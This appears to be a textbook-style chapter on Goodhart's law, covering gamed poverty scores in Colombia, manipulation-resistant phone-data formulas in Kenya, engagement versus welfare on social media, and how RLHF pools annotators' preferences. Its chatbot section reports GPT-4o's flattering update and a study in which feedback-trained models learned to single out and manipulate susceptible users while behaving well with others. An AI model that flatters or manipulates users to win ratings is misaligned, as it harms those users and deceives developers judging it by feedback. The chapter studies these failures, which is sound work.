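Every allocation method described so far treats people's traits as fixed. It assumes, for example, that the office's formula has no effect on whether a family has a thatched roof. But once money depends on a trait, people have a reason to change it, hide it or persuade an official to record it wrongly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

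Social media companies and chatbot developers treat what people do as evidence of what people want, and use it to decide what to show them next. This can change what people do, and eventually what they want.

### Altered poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s the Colombian government had poor neighbourhoods surveyed door to door and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, people with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

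Local governments ran the interviews and received the formula for the score sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap kept growing until 2003. National household surveys, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, show no such gap, so changes in the economy can't explain the gap in the scores.

Much of the cheating seems to have happened in government offices, though some applicants may also have lied. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had the same supervisor, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same score of 31. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97 percent of whom scored below 47. Some may have been real neighbours living in similar homes, but that wouldn't produce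 a gap exactly at the cut-off.

The gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians lowered scores to win votes. Before they had the formula, they could use the interviews themselves to win votes, because many people thought that being interviewed was enough to qualify. Local governments interviewed more people around elections. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

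### Hidden televisions and avoided jobs

Households also respond to the rules. Björkegren and colleagues describe an Indonesian experiment in which a census asked some households whether they had a flat-screen television. Being asked led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey.

Hiding a television makes the data less accurate but does the family little harm, while turning down a job can harm it much more. When the Indonesian government cut fuel subsidies in 2005, 2008 and 2013, it gave households cash to make up for the loss, and Pritadrajati studied how this affected work. Formal employment fell by about 8 percent during the year that followed the later rounds. Recipients were less likely to start formal jobs but no more likely to leave them.

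The payments didn't shrink as people earned more, so taking a formal job carried no immediate penalty. But the government used employment status and occupation to rank households in the later rounds. Pritadrajati suggests that people near the cut-off feared losing future help if they took a formal job.

The effect was short-lived, and not every study finds one. *Do Short-Term Unconditional Cash Transfers Change Behaviour and Preferences?* (Al Izzati, Suryadarma and Suryahadi, 2023) found no evidence that a short-term payment in Indonesia changed behaviour or preferences. The explanation is more convincing for Uruguay, where a programme explicitly tied eligibility to registered earnings, and where formal employment also fell.

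### A formula that expects manipulation

An office that used only traits nobody can change would lose a lot of useful information. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) instead estimate how hard each trait is to change and include this in the formula.

Suppose a rule pays *β* for each phone call, and making *m* more calls than usual costs a person ½*cm*² in money and effort. The person's net gain, *βm* − ½*cm*², is largest when

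*m = β/c*

One rule paid people for using their phones like someone with a high income. It added 0.625 US cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated *c* was 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so the formula predicts that a typical person would make about 1 more call a week and send 11 fewer texts.

If everyone did exactly this, the office could correct for it by adding 11 texts to each person's total. Manipulation does more damage when some people find it easier than others, just as under-reported income matters more when some people lie more readily. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate the measures found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Under the formula, the person at the 90th percentile changes their behaviour twice as much and gains twice as much from it.

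In a programme with a fixed number of places, people who can easily change their score take places from equally poor people who can't. People with advanced technical skills found manipulation 9 percent easier on average, but most of the differences between people had no such obvious explanation. In Colombia, those who benefited included people whose local officials were willing to alter their records.

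Manipulation can occasionally help an office find the right people. If a programme requires a long wait in a queue, someone without paid work may find it easier to wait than someone who would lose a day's wages, so the office can learn something from who is willing to wait. Whether manipulation helps or harms depends on whether the people who find it easiest are the ones the programme is meant to reach.

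### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 people in Nairobi, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers

1. recorded people's normal phone use for several weeks;
2. offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to estimate how hard each was to change;
3. built standard formulas and manipulation-resistant ones to predict traits such as income and intelligence;
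4. paid people according to the predictions, and showed some of them the formula.

People could change their texts more easily than their calls, and their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones. The resistant formula for income therefore gave incoming texts no weight and had a smaller penalty for each outgoing text, 0.107 cents instead of 0.395. The weight on outgoing calls barely changed.

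The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the traits, in dollars.

| Formula | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. If an office published the resistant formula instead, its error would be only 9 percent higher than with the standard formula kept secret. The resistant formula was clearly better when people could see it, but the difference was not statistically significant for income alone. The phone data also explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income. The experiment is good evidence that the resistant formula helps, but not that phone data are a sound basis for deciding who is poor.

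Secrecy limited manipulation in the experiment. People who knew only that the app rewarded "high-income" behaviour often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But formulas can leak, and people rejected by a programme have a reasonable claim to know why. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out how a Kenyan lender's system made its decisions, then took $30,000 in a day.

A secret formula may also make honest people more cautious. A family that doesn't know which changes could make it lose help might avoid anything that makes it look better off, or it might ignore the rules altogether. Pritadrajati notes that researchers know little about which response is more common.

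Many companies keep their formula secret and retrain it when people learn to beat it. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, retraining never produced a stable formula. Each new formula put little weight on whatever people had just been manipulating, so they stopped manipulating it, and the next formula weighted it heavily again. The average squared error stayed above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the formula designed to resist manipulation.

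### When more use means less welfare

A social media company can't easily observe how much its service benefits people, but it can count how many posts they read. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this count can mislead even a company that cares only about its users.

They compare the company to a host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope that the host takes the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side that reacts to the latest post and a reflective side that decides whether the visit is worthwhile. Let

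- *v* be the average value of a post to the reflective side, while it is still interested;
- *W* be the value of spending the same time elsewhere;
- *q* be the chance, after each post, that the reflective side is still interested;
- *p* be the chance that a post makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that, the user continues for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, which have no value and take up time. So for anyone who visits,

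*posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

If welfare would be negative, the reflective side decides not to visit. The table applies the formulas to an invented example in which *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Type of content | *q* | *p* | Posts read | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop reading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
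| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Even harder | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Users read 14 posts in both the second and third rows, but one change has raised their welfare and the other has almost eliminated it. A company that looked only at the number of posts read couldn't tell which had happened. If it kept making its content harder to stop reading, use would keep rising until people suddenly quit.

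The model allows for some compelling content to be good for people. If a change makes posts both more compelling and more valuable, welfare can rise at first and fall later. The model assumes that a person's reflective side is right about what is good for them. This seems reasonable for someone who reads until 3 a.m. and regrets it, but it is the same kind of judgment as trusting a person's earlier plan to save over their later decision to spend.

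### What users say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts people engage with to the posts they say they want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). One set was the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on predictions such as whether the user would reply or linger. The other was the ten latest from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the posts without being told which set each came from.

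Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the other set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's posts were angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and left users feeling worse about those opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, so engagement seems to be a particularly poor guide to what people want from political content.

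The researchers then picked the ten posts each user most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and hostile, but mainly because fewer came from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. Asking people what they want doesn't necessarily produce a feed that is good for society. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so a real feed might offer more civil posts from the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell without users seeing more from their own side.

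Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study that asked 715 users of X about their values, rather than about individual posts, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The team built a browser extension that reorders the feed by the user's stated values, but the study's lead author warned that this could simply echo people's existing tastes.

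### Paying people to leave

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stay away from a site that would make them worse off. If real users did the same, paying them to leave should not make them happier. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then randomly selected some of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

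People who left Facebook reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If this were a gain in life satisfaction on a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be 0.18 points for four weeks, worth about £180 at the UK government's value for a WELLBY. Leaving Facebook would then count as a benefit, whereas the payments people demanded imply a loss of about $100.

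One explanation is that people overestimate how much they would miss Facebook. After the experiment, those who had left used it less than the others and asked for up to 14 percent less money to leave again. That drop is too small to explain the whole conflict. Another explanation is that people value things that don't make them happier. Those who left knew less about the news, and someone might sensibly accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed or keep in touch with relatives.

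Allcott and a larger team ran two much bigger experiments before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people in total. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), they reported that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with leaving for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041. Both effects are small, and they were measured before an election, when social media may be unusually unpleasant.

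A third explanation doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked American college students about leaving alone and about everyone leaving together. The amounts are averages for four weeks.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
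| Amount they would pay for everyone at their college to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |

A student who quits TikTok while everyone else stays misses what the others are talking about, so staying can be the best choice even for someone who wishes the platform didn't exist. A company that counted each student's $59 as a benefit of TikTok would be including the harm of being left out, which TikTok itself creates.

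### Chatbots that agree too much

Chatbot developers can ask users whether an answer was good. The replies should be better evidence than how long users stayed, but people also enjoy being agreed with. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

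In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping excessive agreement in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreement and released it anyway. The ratings were probably one of several causes of the excessive agreement, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect.

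Later experiments support this explanation. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to an over-agreeable model about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward harmful answers.

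Average ratings can also hide harm to a few users. In a 2024 study of simulated conversations, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to win positive feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This reverses the gaming seen in Colombia, because the system learns to exploit the people who supply the measure.

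### Which preferences count

So far, we could in principle have improved the measure by asking people more carefully what they want, but this stops working if the system can change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues studied how a system should act when its choices affect the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

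Suppose a news app must spend a year showing Ida either long articles, which she likes, or celebrity gossip, which she doesn't. Half a year of articles is worth 6 to her now, and half a year of gossip is worth 1. But after six months of gossip she would come to love it, and another six months would then be worth 14.

| Preferences used to judge the year | Articles | Gossip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
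| Those she has at the start | 12 | 2 | Articles |
| Those she has at each moment | 12 | 15 | Gossip |
| Those she has at the end | 12 | 28 | Gossip |

An app that maximises Ida's satisfaction at each moment will choose gossip, even though she doesn't want to become someone who loves it. This resembles Parfit's case of a drug that creates a desire and then satisfies it. The table also assumes a common scale for the present and later Ida, although their tastes differ.

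Using only her present preferences avoids this manipulation, but it also rules out good changes in what she prefers. A child who hates practising the piano may later be very glad that someone made them continue. A system that always followed the child's initial preferences would never teach them anything they didn't already want to learn.

Another proposal is to use the preferences Ida would have developed without the app. This would allow her tastes to change while giving the app no reason to steer them. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted. Her tastes without the app might also be shaped by advertising or, like the adaptive preferences Sen warned about, by having few opportunities.

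A developer could also build a system that optimises only the next recommendation. It would have no incentive to plan a change in Ida's tastes, but it might still cause one. If she clicks on gossip slightly more often each week, an app that recommends more of what she clicks on could leave her with the same tastes as a system that planned the change.

A more cautious rule allows the system to influence someone only if the result is better according to both their earlier and their later preferences. In the example, Ida prefers articles now and would prefer gossip only after her tastes had changed, so the app should leave them alone. But the rule would also forbid the piano lessons if the child would at first rather do something else. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be very useful.

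A system can also be more cautious when its estimates are uncertain. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose that an app should suggest an outing only if it is likely enough that the person's enjoyment will outweigh the burden of getting there. Otherwise, the app would suggest something safer or make no suggestion. They tested this on simulated travellers, whose benefits could be observed directly. A real app would have to estimate those benefits, and if it learned from where people went after following its advice, it could again treat the effects of that advice as evidence of their preferences.

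## Combining people's preferences in training language models

A developer who trains one chatbot for millions of people has to combine their preferences, even if those preferences never change. Developers usually do this by asking people to choose between two answers and pooling the choices. Pooling involves a comparison between people, though developers rarely say so.

### Turning choices into a reward

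The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently. They then

1. show people a question with two possible answers, and ask which answer is better;
2. fit a reward model, a program that can score any answer, to these choices;
3. adjust the language model so that it gives higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

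The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards for two answers, then

*chance that a person chooses A = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))*

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73 percent chance of winning, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. With only two answers, if people chose A a fraction *p* of the time, the fitted difference in rewards is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

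In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the method treats annotators, the people who make the choices, as interchangeable. It attributes their disagreements to random error in judging which answer is really better. This is reasonable for a question about arithmetic, but not for one about whether a grieving person needs advice or sympathy.

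### Consistency as the unit of utility

We can also apply the formula to one person at a time, with that person's utilities in place of the rewards:

*chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))*

Here *β* measures how consistently the person chooses the answer they prefer. It is unrelated to the effect of income on life satisfaction, which is also written *β* in earlier sections. We can infer only the product of *β* and the utility gap from choices. If Ida chooses the shorter answer 88 percent of the time, the product is 2, but the gap could be 2 with a *β* of 1, or 1 with a *β* of 2.

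Setting *β* to 1 for everyone means measuring utility by how consistently each person chooses. If Omar chooses the shorter answer only 73 percent of the time, his gain from it counts as half of Ida's. He may care less, or he may have been tired or reading in his second language. Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable improvement, has the same weakness.

### When the reward and the average disagree

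Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A by 2 units, the other 40 percent prefer answer B by 6, and *β* is 1 for everyone.

| Group | Share of people | A's utility minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 60% | +2 | 88.1% |
| Prefer B | 40% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | −1.2 | 52.9% |

People choose A about 53 percent of the time, so the fitted reward is 0.12 higher for A, but average utility is 1.2 higher for B. The second group's choices hardly show how strongly its members feel, because someone who prefers B by 6 already chooses it almost every time. Even if the second group preferred B by 600, people overall would still choose A more than half the time.

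To say that B is better on average, we have to assume that one unit of utility is the same size of gain for everyone. If B's supporters differ from A's only in being three times as consistent, their 6 units equal only 2 of the other group's, and A is better on average by 0.4. People would make the same choices in both cases.

A small difference in reward can have a large effect on the finished model. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.12 higher. After training, the model could give A 53 percent of the time, 76 percent of the time or almost always, depending on how strongly the developer pushes it towards high rewards.

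More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because if everyone preferred A by 0.12, people would also choose it 53 percent of the time, and A really would be better on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that such ambiguity is unavoidable unless the chance of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with the utility gap, which it doesn't under the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Pooling as a form of voting

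With more than two answers, pooling amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by how often each would beat another answer picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

They give the example of a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. This saves most students a little time but could keep a poor student from going to college.

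Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. This condition might hold for small differences in taste, but not for the Pell Grant, which matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled choices alone.

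Counting votes prevents anyone from dominating the result by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics reply that these answers are often bland.

The result also depends on which other answers are on the list, which is harder to defend. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, so A wins. Now the developer adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so B's average win rate is 70 percent and it now has the highest reward. The rubbish dump had a similar effect when we rescaled everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. Language models produce many near-copies of the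 same answer, so the problem is likely to be common. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that used the low end of each answer's range did so 13 percent of the time, but was slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This is good evidence that pooling annotators' judgements hides conflicts, although the conflict here was between two sets of instructions and not between people's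 interests.

### How far the result can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average utility can be lost by pooling people's preferences. They divide the highest average utility any model could achieve by the average utility of the trained model, and call the worst case of this ratio the distortion. A distortion of 2 means that the trained model might achieve only half the average utility that was possible. The calculation assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same *β*, so it treats different people's utilities as comparable.

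If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))*

when there are many possible answers. The table evaluates this formula for three values of *β*. The last column is the upper limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF without the penalty for drifting from the original model.

| *β* | Chance of choosing the better answer when the gap is 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
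|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 5.0 | 25 |

The worst case gets worse as people become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. For example, suppose *β* is 5, and 20 percent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 80 percent get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. Every answer then wins about half of its comparisons with every other, so the developer can't tell which one is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and each other answer's is 0.08.

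RLHF can do much worse once the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward model fits the pairs that annotators compared most often, so it may rank two rarely compared answers in the wrong order. If the original model mostly gives those two answers, the penalty keeps the trained model mostly giving them too. The distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*.

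Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other allowed mix when people compare an answer from each, rather than giving each answer a score. These results are for worst cases, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses in ordinary use.

One chatbot can also give different answers to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the guarantee to every group in a list the developer chooses in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues also assume the same *β* for everyone. Their test treats the ratings as utilities, so it depends on people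 using the rating scale in the same way.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

A developer may care about how utility is spread as well as the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

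One comparison per person can't support such a rule. If nobody cares whether they get A or B, people choose A half the time. They also choose A half the time if half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, so we can't use the pooled data to tell serious conflict from indifference.

Two comparisons per person can distinguish indifferent people from those with strong preferences. Suppose each person also compares a second pair of answers that differ in the same way as A and B. Indifferent people will make matching choices only about half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always do so. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to determine how many people have each kind of preference. Their proofs assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as length or tone.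 The developer must also record which choices came from the same person.

This still isn't enough to identify who is worst off, because choices don't reveal levels of well-being. A developer who wants to help the worst off has to choose a common zero as well as a common unit.

### Who loses under the standard rules

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set the zero at what a person would get if the model chose between the two answers at random. They used choices by 2,387 annotators from a dataset covering five countries, and estimated each annotator's preferences separately from 15 features of the answers. They then calculated how well each annotator would do under three rules:

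- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of everyone's utilities.
- RLHF pools the choices without recording who made them.
- A random dictatorship picks an annotator at random and gives the answer that person prefers, so nobody can gain by lying about their preferences.

Under all three rules, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers then added a floor to limit how much anyone can lose. This protected the people who would have lost most, but it lowered the average, and a stricter floor lowered the average more.

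The earlier example with answers A and B shows why. If the model always gives B, its supporters gain 3 compared with a random choice and A's supporters lose 1, so the average gain is 0.6. If nobody may lose more than 0.5, the model can give B at most 75 percent of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.3. If nobody may lose anything, the model has to choose at random and the gain disappears. These limits usually reduce the average gain less when the model answers many questions, because a person who loses on one can gain on another.

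A floor has the same effect as giving extra welfare weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that most of the loss from a floor came from protecting a small number of annotators. However, their estimates of how much each annotator's participation lowers others' welfare are noisy. When they made the estimates twice, using a different half of each person's choices each time, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.39.

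In four datasets, the researchers found that random dictatorship also lowered the total, and that the drop was larger where people disagreed more. The last column shows the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides of a question.

| Choices about | Utility lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
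| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a car should spare in a crash | 41.8% | 0.41 |

All these figures are calculated from estimated preferences, not from the experiences of people who used the resulting models. Utility is again measured by how consistently people choose, so annotators who chose erratically count for less in the total. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would remove this effect but bring back the rubbish dump problem.

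### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

Asking people is expensive, so developers often use a language model to predict what a person would choose. The predictions are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a rule for deciding which predictions to replace with real answers. The next question goes to the person for whom this product is largest:

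*expected error removed × person's weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)*

With *ρ* at 1, the rule ignores how accurately the data already represent someone. Lower values of *ρ* favour the people whose preferences the data represent worst. The last factor works like the standard formula for welfare weights, with 1 − *ρ* in place of the inequality parameter. But the rule distributes accuracy, not well-being. Someone whose preferences are easy to predict may still be badly off, and a chatbot that predicts them perfectly may do little to help.

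The researchers tested the rule mainly on invented people with written profiles, and replaced 20 percent of the predictions. With *ρ* at 1, doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of these people raised accuracy for that group by 9 to 10 percentage points. The group received more than a third of the questions, and accuracy fell both on average and for the worst-represented people. Lowering *ρ* to −5 reversed part of that loss, but the chosen group gained less.

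They then trained language models on the resulting data. The rule achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that came from replacing every prediction, so it is a promising way to save money. The choice of weights mattered much less after training. In the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings, average accuracy, accuracy for the chosen group and accuracy for the worst-represented people each varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. A developer could therefore give a neglected group extra weight in data collection and end up with a model that is hardly any more accurate for that group.

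### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can also offer a finished model pairs of outcomes and fit utilities to its choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using outcomes that involved different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country they fitted the curve

*U(N) = a* ln(*N*) *+ b*

where *N* is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Lives in the United States also ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. If someone asked the model directly, it might deny any such preference.

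These rates come from one model's choices, much as Mononen's method would infer a planner's comparisons from the planner's rankings. They don't measure who would gain more from being saved or show why the choices follow this pattern. The researchers suspect that training data explains why larger models have similar utilities, but they didn't test whether pooled human preferences cause the differences between countries.

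The exact rates are also sensitive to the curve. Suppose one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 higher than one American life. The exchange rate is exp(2.3), or about 10, if *a* is 1 for American lives, and about 100 if *a* is 0.5. The estimated value of unpaid care depended on the effect of income in the same way.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the choices aren't random. The curve often fitted very well, and the largest models made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three outcomes checked. But a model that is consistent under one wording can give quite different answers under another.

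Later studies of other trade-offs differ on how much the wording matters. *EconEvals* (2025) measured the interest rates implied by six models' choices between money now and money later. Changing the names of the people in the question, which is a mild test, made almost no difference, and 98 percent of the variation came from the choice of model. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes as much as 100-fold.

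*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' advice on high-stakes decisions when the question described the same risks as possible gains or as possible losses. The advice differed 34 percent of the time between the two descriptions, compared with 7 percent when researchers repeated the same description. The closest test to the exchange rates is *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), which asked models how much people in different countries should be paid for their time. Two of the five models gave similar answers under three wordings, while the other three models' answers varied substantially. GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, for example, differed clearly between continents under two wordings but hardly at all under the third.

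None of these four studies included questions about lives, so they can't show that the ten-to-one rate is wrong. But they are a good reason to repeat the measurement in several wordings and languages before treating the rate as a fixed property of GPT-4o or assuming that newer models share it.
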